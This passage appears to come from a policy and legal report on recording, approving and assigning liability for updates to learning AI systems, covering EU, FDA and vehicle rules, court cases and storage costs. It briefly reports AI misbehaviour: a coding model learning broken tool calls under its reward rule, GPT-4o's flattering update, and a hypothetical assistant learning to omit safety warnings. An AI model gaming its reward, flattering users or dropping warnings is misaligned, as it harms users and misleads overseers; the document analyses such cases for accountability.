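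A plan can include automatic updates. The manufacturer must state whether people or software will make each change, and whether every device will get the same version or each hospital's copy will adapt to its own patients. The changes must be specific enough to test by the plan's methods. A program that retrained itself every month and then ran the 1,000-scan test could qualify, but it would be very hard to fit in one that adjusted its weights after every patient without a test in between. If each hospital's copy adapted separately, each would need its own test, and a small hospital might not see 400 brain bleeds in several years.

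The update log comes from the FDA's general quality rules, not from the plan itself. Since February 2026, those rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must review and approve design changes before putting them into effect, and keep records of the changes and the reviews. For a manual update, these records show who approved it and, through the protocol's data requirements, give a fairly good account of its source. For an automatic update, the relevant decision is the earlier one to adopt the plan.

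Outsiders see much less of this. Afdideh and colleagues report that audits of past and current FDA submissions found a persistent lack of transparency, with missing technical details that readers would need to judge how reliable a model is and how it changes. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the AI Act's exception for planned changes fits with the EU's separate law on medical devices.

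### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in cars, vans, lorries and some other vehicles. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, but the United States has not joined the UN agreement behind it. The regulation predates the current interest in learning systems and has no provisions specific to AI, but it requires the most detailed update records of the three regimes.

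A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing updates. The authority's certificate lasts for up to three years. For every update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for, and the software and hardware versions before and after. The carmaker must also confirm in the record that the update passed its tests, and state whether it sought approval from an authority.

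Whether a car's software update needs approval depends on which systems it affects. Before a new model of car can go on sale, an authority has to approve its brakes, steering and other regulated systems. An update to the music player needs a record but no new approval. An update that changes how the car keeps in its lane may affect the steering approval. If it does, the carmaker has to ask the authority to extend that approval or grant a new one.

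The software covered by each approval can have an identification number, which changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number from the car through a standard connection and look it up in the carmaker's register, which lists every relevant software version and data for checking that nobody has altered the software. This links the approved software to the software in use. None of the nine AI providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard offers such a link for its models.

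The records leave out details that matter for a learning system. The carmaker has to state what an update is for, but not which driving data it came from or which reward rule shaped it. The required list does not expressly include a date, although the versions recorded before and after each update show their order. An outside authority approves the updates that need approval, but the regulation does not require the carmaker to record who inside the company signed off the others.

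The regulation also defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version. This definition fits a carmaker that trains a driving model centrally and sends the result to its cars. A car that adjusted its model's weights on the road would receive no package, so it is doubtful that the change would count as an update.

The AI Act does little to fill these gaps, because it leaves vehicles almost entirely to their own legislation. The 2026 amendment did the same for machinery, which includes many robots, but the Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements, including those on logs and monitoring, to the machinery rules. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

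| Regime | Source | Time | Approver | Which updates | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, event logs (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Not specified | Time of events | Not specified for updates | Those that may create a risk or a substantial modification | Contents of an entry about an update; anything older than six months may be gone |
| AI Act, technical documentation (same dates) | General provenance of training data | Dated test reports | Signature on test reports; notified body for some biometric systems | "Relevant" changes | A clear duty to record each automatic update |
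| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Description of training | Date of each updated report | Not specified for each update | New versions; for the most capable models, material changes | Small updates between reports; most prompt edits |
| FDA change control plan, with quality rules | Data and retraining methods in the protocol | Records of changes and reviews | Manufacturer for each manual change; FDA for the plan | All design changes, with new FDA review only for significant ones outside the plan | Public access; learning without a test before each change |
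| UN Regulation 156 | Purpose of the update, but not training data | Order of versions; no express date | Authority, if the update affects an approved system | Every software update the carmaker sends out | Training data; the person responsible inside the company; learning inside the car |

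## Who is liable for a harmful update, and what would the record prove?

Suppose an assistant picks up a dangerous habit from its users and somebody gets hurt. Nobody at the company wrote the habit or knew about it. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is to blame in such a case, but a court usually has to decide only who pays. EU law is fairly direct on that question for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026.

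### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility. Holding someone responsible for a machine's behaviour is fair only if they knew enough about the machine and could control it. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator usually meets both conditions. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so eventually neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either one. Since society is unlikely to give up such machines, nobody will be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

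Someone may still be responsible for a harmful update that nobody could predict. A company that lets a model learn from the public chooses to do so, knowing that the model may learn something bad even if it can't tell what. Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, adds that people usually supervise such systems and can stop or change them, much as a manager can with staff. Cursor's engineers did not foresee that Composer would learn to make broken tool calls, but they had written the reward rule and were able to rewrite it.

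The gap is more plausible when nobody had any reason to look for that kind of harm. It would have been harsh to blame a developer for missing the risk before researchers found that training on insecure code can turn a model hostile, but it would be much less harsh now. This kind of gap closes as knowledge spreads, so the date of an update can affect how much blame anyone deserves.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes an older problem, which arises even in systems that don't learn. When many people contribute to a system, each contribution may be too small or too innocent to make any one of them responsible for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, but other people had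 left out hardware safeguards, tested too little and responded slowly to the first reports. Many people also contributed to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including users who had pressed the thumbs-up button under flattering answers.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain what happened or is required to. An update log can make sure that somebody is able to explain how an update came about, but it can't make an unforeseeable harm somebody's fault.

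### What a named approver adds

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Approving a standing release rule is a milder version of this. When A. Mensah adopted the invented furniture shop's rule 4 in January, Mensah also took on the job of explaining future updates. A regulator then has someone to question, and a person who expects questions has a reason to find out what the tests leave out. Having one person accept responsibility in advance is most useful when many teams contribute, because otherwise each team can truthfully reply that its own change looked fine.

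The person who signs may take blame that belongs elsewhere. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the company. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators and pilots whose instruments had confused them.

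In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, who had been watching a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, but was the only one to face a criminal charge despite having the least say over the design.

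An approver of AI updates could easily end up in the same position. Mensah's signature proves little if Mensah saw a page of passing scores, had an hour to decide, and had no available test that would have shown the problem. The same goes for an engineer who signs because the release software requires a name. The approver should be someone who could have refused, and the record should include what they saw, as the "Evidence" row of the shop's records does. With GPT-4o, that person would be whoever overruled the testers, not the engineer who started the rollout.

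The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly recognises this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by the European Commission's digital technology department, DG CNECT, explains that the Code asks providers to assign four jobs: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people in those jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Naming an approver in a log would be fairer to that person if the company had to show that every approver had enough of these resources. But this commitment is in the Code's safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models.

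### Strict liability for software

Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for defective consumer software as one remedy for the problem of many hands. An injured person would not have to show that anyone was careless, so it would not matter that the carelessness was spread over many people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now applies strict liability to software, whether in the cloud or on the customer's own device, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

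A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose and guide its interpretation, add that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that could develop unexpected behaviour. This comes close to directly answering Matthias's argument. The company doesn't escape liability by showing that it could not predict what its model would learn, because it chose to sell a model that learns.

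One defence leaves part of the responsibility gap open. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Countries may restrict this defence. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, found that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, were keeping it, while Finland's draft law left it out. The wording covers knowledge both at the time of release and while the company still controls the product. If the company can update a model, a paper published a year after launch could therefore weaken the defence.

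The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The Directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. The furniture shop's customer who got store credit instead of a refund would therefore have no claim under it, nor would a job applicant whom biased hiring software ranked last. They would have to rely on other law, such as contract, consumer protection or equality law. Someone who had a medically recognised mental health crisis during conversations with a flattering chatbot might have a claim under the Directive, if the causal link could be proved.

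The Directive is less clear when the harm comes from a chatbot's words. Its recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VI v KRONE* that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A provider could argue that a dangerous answer from its assistant should be treated the same way. The injured person would reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas software produced this answer as it ran, and that the recitals expressly mention damage from the execution of software. The second argument seems stronger when the assistant adapts its instructions to the user, but a court could still accept the first.

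### Liability for later updates

Under the ordinary rule, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This makes sense for a product like a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it is sold. The Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company has control if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Almost every provider of a hosted AI system can do that, so showing that the model was safe at launch will rarely be a defence.

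A substantial modification legally turns the product into a new one. Where product safety rules such as the AI Act define the term, the Directive uses their definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause a substantial modification, and the new product dates from when the modification happens.

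That date has two practical effects. An injured person normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification, unlike a smaller update, starts a new ten-year period. The date can also decide which law applies. An assistant that launched in 2025 comes under the old directive, but if its learning substantially modified it in 2027, the new rules should apply to it from then on. Neither side could easily establish the date without an update log. If the assistant changed a little every day, even a complete log might not contain a single entry that was substantial by itself.

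A deployer can become liable in two ways. If it puts its own name or trademark on the system, the law treats it as a manufacturer from the start. It also becomes one if it makes a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result to others. It can escape liability for the modification by proving that the damage came from a part it didn't modify. This is hard to prove for a fine-tuned model, because a small round of training can affect unrelated behaviour.

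Control also covers modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, and the harder cases will be about whether it gave that permission. A provider that gives deployers a settings page for editing the system prompt has arguably consented to their edits. The provider might reply that it only made the edits technically possible, which the recitals say is not enough to show consent when a third party connects a service or component. A log of who made each edit, and under what terms, would give the court some evidence of whether the provider consented.

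When two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The one that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

### Getting the log into court

An injured person may be unable to see the records on a company's own computers, so the Directive lets a court order disclosure. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The company must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict access to trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

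According to the recitals, evidence includes documents that the company has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A provider with scattered records could therefore have to assemble them into a timeline. National drafts differ on this. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order companies to create such documents. Finland's draft doesn't require a company to create new material and rules out fines for refusing.

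A court also presumes some of the facts in certain situations, though the company may try to disprove them.

| What the court presumes | When it does so | What this means for an update log |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | Hiding an existing log makes the case worse |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | This includes a missing ability to log the product's operation, but only if the law requires that ability |
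| A defect | The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use | The claimant may not need the log |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The company may need the log to show another cause |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Without a log, the company has less with which to reply |

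The last presumption could matter most for learned behaviour. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. Attribution methods often pick out the wrong training data, so few claimants could prove which data caused a model's behaviour. But they may not have to, because the claim is about a defect in the product. A claimant can win without knowing which update introduced it.

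### When and where the rules apply

The new directive originally covered products that went on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive still covered those marketed before that date. A product launched on 9 December would have come under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed this gap by changing the text to "after 8 December 2026".

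A directive binds governments, and each of the 27 member states has to turn it into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), which brings the total to at least four. In Austria, the public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

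The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who sue over a company's fault, including for harms outside the product rules, and would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for its return, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough.

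### One claim, argued twice

In a hypothetical case, a provider launches an assistant for household repairs in January 2027. A chain of DIY shops in Germany offers it on its website under the chain's own name. The provider retrains the model every week on customers' ratings. Customers prefer short answers, so the model learns to leave out warnings.

New weights go live on Monday 12 April. On Thursday 15 April, the chain edits the system prompt to limit answers to 80 words. On Saturday 17 April, a customer in Hamburg asks how to remove limescale and mould from a shower. The assistant recommends an acid descaler and then bleach. The customer uses them together, breathes in chlorine gas and spends two nights in hospital. The customer did not save the conversation, and the provider deletes conversations after 30 days. The customer sues both companies in July.

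In the first version of the case, neither company kept an update log. The provider has only its current model, which gives the warning almost every time because engineers corrected the habit in May. It tests this model and offers the results in its defence. The customer says the April model behaved differently but can't show it. The court orders disclosure, and the provider replies that it has no records of earlier versions. If the court believes this, the provider has withheld nothing, so the presumption about undisclosed evidence does not help the customer.

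The customer can still argue that proof is excessively difficult, and then has to show only that a defect is likely. Complaints from other customers in the same two weeks might be enough, or the judge might find them too vague. If the judge presumes a defect, the provider can't show that its model was safe in April or that the chain's edit was responsible, and the chain can't show that its edit was harmless. The outcome depends largely on how the judge assesses the witnesses.

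In the second version, the provider has a log and the saved weights it refers to, and the chain has a log of its prompts. The logs show which weights and prompt were live on 17 April. A court expert asks the assistant the same question many times in each of four configurations and counts the answers that leave out the warning.

| Weights | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Version of 5 April | 0.5% | 1% |
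| Version of 12 April | 22% | 24% |

The weights clearly made most of the difference. But even the worst configuration gave the warning in 76 percent of answers, so did this customer receive one? Suppose that half of the people who get no warning use the products together, and only 1 percent of those who get one do. If *m* is the share of answers without the warning, the chance that a customer who mixed the products had received no warning is

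$$\frac{0.5\,m}{0.5\,m + 0.01\,(1-m)}$$

With the weights of 12 April and the new prompt, *m* is 0.24 and the chance is 94 percent. If the weights of 5 April had still been live, *m* would have been 0.01 and the chance 34 percent. These behavioural figures are guesses that a real expert would have to defend, but on these figures the strength of the case for the same injury depends on a single date in the log.

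If the court treats the answer as a product's output rather than mere information, both companies are liable. The provider can't rely on the model's good behaviour in January, because it controlled the update. The chain counts as a manufacturer because its name was on the assistant. The customer can collect the whole sum from the chain, which will then use the expert's table to recover most or all of it from the provider. If the table had shown that the prompt rather than the update made the difference, the provider would have used it against the chain.

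The users who taught the model to drop warnings owe nothing under the Directive, because they were not manufacturers or sellers and each had only pressed a thumbs-up button. Their part in the result doesn't reduce the companies' liability, even if some of them deliberately gave bad ratings to answers with warnings. But the court could reduce the compensation if the customer had ignored a clear warning on the bleach bottle.

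Suppose the provider's log also contains the approver's name and the note "Passed release rule 2; no test covers safety warnings." These details add little to the strict liability claim, because the customer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. They matter much more if the customer brings a separate negligence claim, or if a regulator asks why nobody wrote the missing test.

### American courts

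In the United States, most of the relevant law belongs to the states, and an injured person usually argues both negligence and product liability. A negligence claim needs proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. A well-known test, from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution *B* with the probability *P* of the harm times the size *L* of the loss. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

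$$B < P\,L$$

Suppose the provider of the repair assistant could test each update for missing warnings for $2,000. If one update in 200 drops the warnings and such an update causes $1 million of injuries on average, the expected loss is $5,000 per update, so the test is worth its cost. The best evidence for the one-in-200 rate would probably be the provider's own log. If the log showed that earlier updates had dropped warnings, the provider could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect this failure.

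Product liability in most states is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design. For defects in the design itself, many states expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, which brings the claim much closer to negligence. When an update to an AI system causes harm, the previous version is an obvious candidate for that alternative. A log showing that the version of 5 April gave the warning, and that a rollback would have taken a day, would be strong evidence that a safer design was available.

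American judges also distinguish a product from the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot he had used. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

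*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows how a claimant can use a history of changes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued for negligence and product liability. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before his death. They relied partly on the dated guidelines for model behaviour that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The dates can show that the rules changed before the conversations, but not that the changes affected what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, or that what it wrote caused his death.

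A Florida case against Tesla concerned a record the company said it could not find. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit two people beside a road in Key Largo and killed one of them. The claimants' expert recovered data from the car's computer, including signs that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla soon afterwards. Tesla denied deliberately hiding it. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and made it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Other evidence about Autopilot also counted against Tesla, so we cannot tell how much the missing data affected the verdict.

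Disclosure before trial is generally broader in America than in Europe. A claimant can demand relevant documents and question the person who approved the update under oath. But the federal rules are fairly lenient about lost electronic records. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then loses them through carelessness, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never wrote a record, or deleted it under an ordinary policy before anyone was hurt, will often face no penalty.

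Federal evidence rules also generally prevent a claimant from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so the entry for the May correction would usually be inadmissible for that purpose in a federal trial. The Directive has a weaker rule, under which a later, better update is not enough by itself to make the earlier version defective. Under both rules, logging a fix is less risky for a company than its managers might suppose.

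### Why a company might write less down

A log helps a careful company show what it tested, when it learned of a problem and how quickly it acted, and pass liability on to a supplier or customer who was at fault. But a careless company's log may contain a warning that someone ignored, and managers have to decide what to record before they know whether a jury will consider them careful. A complete log of several hundred updates is almost certain to contain an entry that looks bad after an accident, even if the decision was reasonable at the time.

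This worry has affected record-keeping before. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in an antitrust case that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. For years, Google had automatically deleted many of its employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. Mehta wrote of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but imposed no penalty for it. The case did not involve AI updates, but an AI company's lawyers could likewise advise employees to avoid leaving a record of their discussions about a doubtful release.

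The EU's rules deal well with a company that has a log and hides it, since the court then presumes a defect. They also give companies less reason to avoid keeping records. In a negligence case, a company may benefit if nobody can prove what its staff knew. Under strict liability, what they knew is mostly irrelevant, so a company without records gains little and loses evidence it could use in its defence. Legal advice seems to be moving in this direction. The law firm Reed Smith tells its clients to find out where their testing and software-update information is and how quickly they could collect it. It also warns that conversations with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so sending a log through the legal department may not keep it out of court.

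The rules are weaker against a company that never starts a log. The Directive covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a record that was never made. A missing log leads to a presumption of defect only if another law required it, and none of the major regimes requires a complete update log. The presumption for excessive difficulty partly helps the claimant, who still has to show that a defect is likely without the dated versions that would show it. If a company deletes its log once it expects a claim, the consequences depend largely on national law, because the Directive lets each country set the penalties for failing to disclose.

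Companies will probably keep recording weights, dates and test scores, because their engineers need these to run the system and software logs them automatically. Candid comments are more likely to go unrecorded. OpenAI's Model Behavior team put its doubts about version HH in writing. If a company's lawyers told such a team to raise doubts only in person, the log could contain all the technical data and still not show what the approver had heard.

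Aviation has a partial remedy for this. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the mistake was not deliberate or criminal. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. A similar rule for AI updates could protect a tester who records a doubt, while leaving the company liable for how it responded. The rule would have to be narrow, because keeping every internal warning out of court would also hide the evidence that an injured person most needs.

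## What would it cost to store the records and run the approvals?

Fear of lawsuits is one reason to keep fewer records, and expense is another. A bare list of updates costs almost nothing to store, even if the model changes several times a day. But the training data and old checkpoints for those updates can take up a billion times as much space, and somebody qualified has to find the time to approve the changes.

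### A small index and a large archive

An update record can stay short if it points to the evidence instead of containing it. An index lists the source, time and approver of each update, with the location and hash of every supporting file. The files, mainly training data and checkpoints, go into an archive. A company can then keep the index and the archive for different periods, for example by deleting checkpoints after a year but keeping the index permanently.

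Suppose a provider has a model with a trillion weights, stores each weight in two bytes, and releases an update every five hours, as Cursor could with Composer. That makes 1,752 updates a year. Each record takes 2 kilobytes, enough for about 300 words, and each update learns from five billion tokens at four bytes apiece. (The five billion is a guess, since Jackson and colleagues give Composer's figure only as "billions".)

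We can estimate the price of storage from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a log of share and options orders that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (27 March 2026), the log's 2025 budget included about $122 million in cloud fees for 820 to 830 petabytes of data, or roughly $148,000 per petabyte (a thousand terabytes) a year. The fees also cover processing, so the rate is probably high for storage alone, though discounts for such a large customer lower it.

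| What the provider keeps | Size per update | Size per year of updates | Cost of keeping them for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update records | 2 kilobytes | 3.5 megabytes | Less than a cent |
| Training data | 20 gigabytes | 35 terabytes | $5,200 |
| Full checkpoints | 2 terabytes | 3.5 petabytes | $519,000 |

Ojewale and colleagues describe audit trails as feasible with "modest overhead". That is clearly true of the index, since a year of records is about the size of one phone photo. The overhead is larger for the checkpoints because they accumulate. A provider that kept them for ten years, the period the EU's AI Act requires for technical documentation, would end up storing 35 petabytes at a cost of $5.2 million a year.

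Repeating an update exactly requires the whole training state, not only the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the weight. Saving all of this takes about 14 bytes per weight, compared with two for the weights alone. Saving it at every update would take 25 petabytes a year, at a cost of $3.6 million.

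How large these sums look beside the cost of training depends on the model's design. A common estimate is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6NT$$

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens. If the model uses all trillion weights, one update takes 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. An H100 processor manages perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second in practice, so the update needs about 20,800 processor-hours. At $2.50 an hour, which is about what Goodfire paid for its experiments, that is $52,000 per update and $91 million a year. Storing the checkpoints adds only 0.6 percent.

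However, many models of this size use only a small part of their weights for each token. If a model uses 50 billion weights per token, an update costs about $2,600 and a year of updates costs $4.6 million, so storing the checkpoints adds 11 percent. Keeping one checkpoint for ten years would then cost slightly more than the update that produced it.

### Storing less

The easiest saving is cold storage, which is slower to read but costs about 18 percent as much as ordinary storage, judging by estimates for old trading data from CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges run the Consolidated Audit Trail. Investigators can usually wait a few hours for a file, but the provider should keep the last few versions ready for use because a rollback can't wait that long.

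The provider could also store only the differences between one checkpoint and the next. A two-byte number holds two or three significant digits, so a very small adjustment often rounds away and leaves the stored weight unchanged. Suppose an update changes 5 percent of the stored weights. The provider needs one bit per weight to mark which ones changed (125 gigabytes) and two bytes for each new value (100 gigabytes), for a total of 225 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 for a full copy. If most of the weights change at every update, this method saves little or no space. To rebuild a version, the provider starts from a full copy and applies every later difference in order, so one damaged file prevents it from rebuilding the versions that follow. Storing a new full copy each week limits how many versions can be lost this way.

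Another option is to train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, LoRA trains two smaller tables, of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and adds their product to the original. That is 320,000 new numbers instead of 100 million. At the same ratio, an adapter for the whole model takes 6.4 gigabytes. But an adapter can change the model in fewer ways than full training can, and few companies will choose a training method just to save storage.

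Thinning means deleting most old checkpoints on a schedule. The provider might keep every version for 30 days and one a week after that. An investigator could then trace a habit the model picked up last spring to a particular week, but not to one of the 33 or 34 updates made that week. OpenAI took about four months to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins, so 30 days is rather short. The provider should at least stop deleting checkpoints when a serious complaint arrives.

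Finally, the provider can keep the training data, settings and random seeds, save the full training state once a month, and repeat the training if anyone needs a version in between. This takes little space, but an exact rerun also needs the original order of additions, the old software, suitable chips and all the users' conversations. On average the provider would have to repeat 73 updates to reach the version it wanted.

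| Method | Space for a year of updates | Cost for a year | Getting one version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint, ready for use | 3.5 petabytes | $519,000 | Immediate |
| Every checkpoint, in cold storage | 3.5 petabytes | $94,000 | A wait, possibly of hours |
| Weekly checkpoints and differences | 490 terabytes | $72,000 | Up to 33 differences to apply |
| Every checkpoint for 30 days, then one a week | 380 terabytes | $57,000 | Impossible for most older versions |
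| Monthly training states, data and seeds | 200 terabytes | $30,000 | About $190,000 of computing |
| Original model and adapters | 13 terabytes | $2,000 | Immediate |

Keeping the differences between versions in cold storage would cost about $13,000 a year, and on these assumptions that is the best choice for a model like Composer. It would preserve every version for less than a third of one percent of even the cheaper training bill. Relying on repeating the training would cost less each year, but a single rerun would use up roughly four years of those savings. Storing the training data, which investigators need anyway, would add little to the cost.

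### When every user has a separate version

Each memory belongs to one user, so the number of updates grows with the number of users. If an assistant has ten million users and changes five memory entries a week for each of them, it makes 2.6 billion updates a year. At about a kilobyte per record, close to what Saidi measured for signed changes, a year's records would fill 2.6 terabytes and cost less than $400 a year to store.

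Separate adapters take up far more space. Even a small adapter of 50 megabytes for each of 10 million users comes to 500 terabytes. Keeping a new version every week adds up to 26 petabytes a year, or $3.8 million. This is more than seven times the cost of keeping the shared model's checkpoints, and most of the money would go to storing adapters for users who will never complain. Keeping only the last four versions for each user would cut the bill to about $300,000, but nobody could then examine a habit that began more than a month ago.

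Companies may settle on something in between. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Storing weekly versions for 2,000 business customers, each with a 6.4-gigabyte adapter, would cost about $99,000 a year. That is affordable, but somebody would have to approve 104,000 updates a year.

### How many updates can one person approve?

A full-time approver who works *H* hours a year on *U* updates has

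$$m = \frac{60H}{U}$$

minutes for each. With 1,700 working hours, that is 58 minutes for each update to the shared model. For the 2,000 business adapters it is 59 seconds, and for ten million users' weekly adapters it is about a hundredth of a second.

In fifty-eight minutes, a person can read perhaps 20,000 of the five billion tokens an update is trained on, so the approver has to rely on test scores and a small sample of answers. Updates also arrive every five hours, day and night, and covering every hour of the year takes at least five people. Without that coverage, an update that is ready on Friday evening waits until Monday, when a dozen more are behind it, and the delay defeats the purpose of updating so often.

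The hours below are assumptions, but they give an idea of how the forms of approval compare for one shared model.

| Form of approval | Decisions by a person each year | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of a quarterly release | 4 | 80 hours | 320 |
| Signature on each five-hourly update, after reading the scores | 1,752 | 10 minutes | 292 |
| Signature on each five-hourly update, after also reading changed answers | 1,752 | 1 hour | 1,752 |
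| Standing rule, with a person checking the 2 percent of updates that software flags | 35, plus 4 reviews of the rule | 4 hours; 20 hours for each review | 220 |
| Automatic test alone | 0 | None | 0 |

At $100 an hour, even the most thorough of these costs about $175,000, a third of the price of keeping every checkpoint ready for use. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than paying them, because someone who has read 600 pages of passing scores since January is unlikely to read the next page closely.

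Approval becomes a formality when the approver would have signed whatever the record contained. A log can give some warning if it includes how long each record was open before the approver signed it and how many updates the approver refused. But a year without a refusal may just mean that all the updates were good. Airports have a better test for the people who watch luggage scanners. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. A company could similarly add a deliberately faulty update to the queue once a month, with a safeguard against releasing it, and see whether the approver refuses it.

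For frequent updates, the standing rule is the best use of reviewers' time. Spending four hours on each of 35 doubtful updates should catch more problems than spending ten minutes on each of 1,752, provided that the software flags the right ones. Memory entries are too numerous for any staff to review. At ten seconds each, 2.6 billion entries a year would occupy about 4,200 people full time. If users approved their own entries, each would be interrupted 260 times a year, for a total of 43 minutes, and most would soon click "OK" without reading.

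### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a useful precedent for a large compulsory log. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators used to investigate suspicious trading by combining records from many exchanges and brokers, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan a single log that would track every order from its origin through any routing, change, cancellation or trade. The exchanges and FINRA reported the system complete in July 2024.

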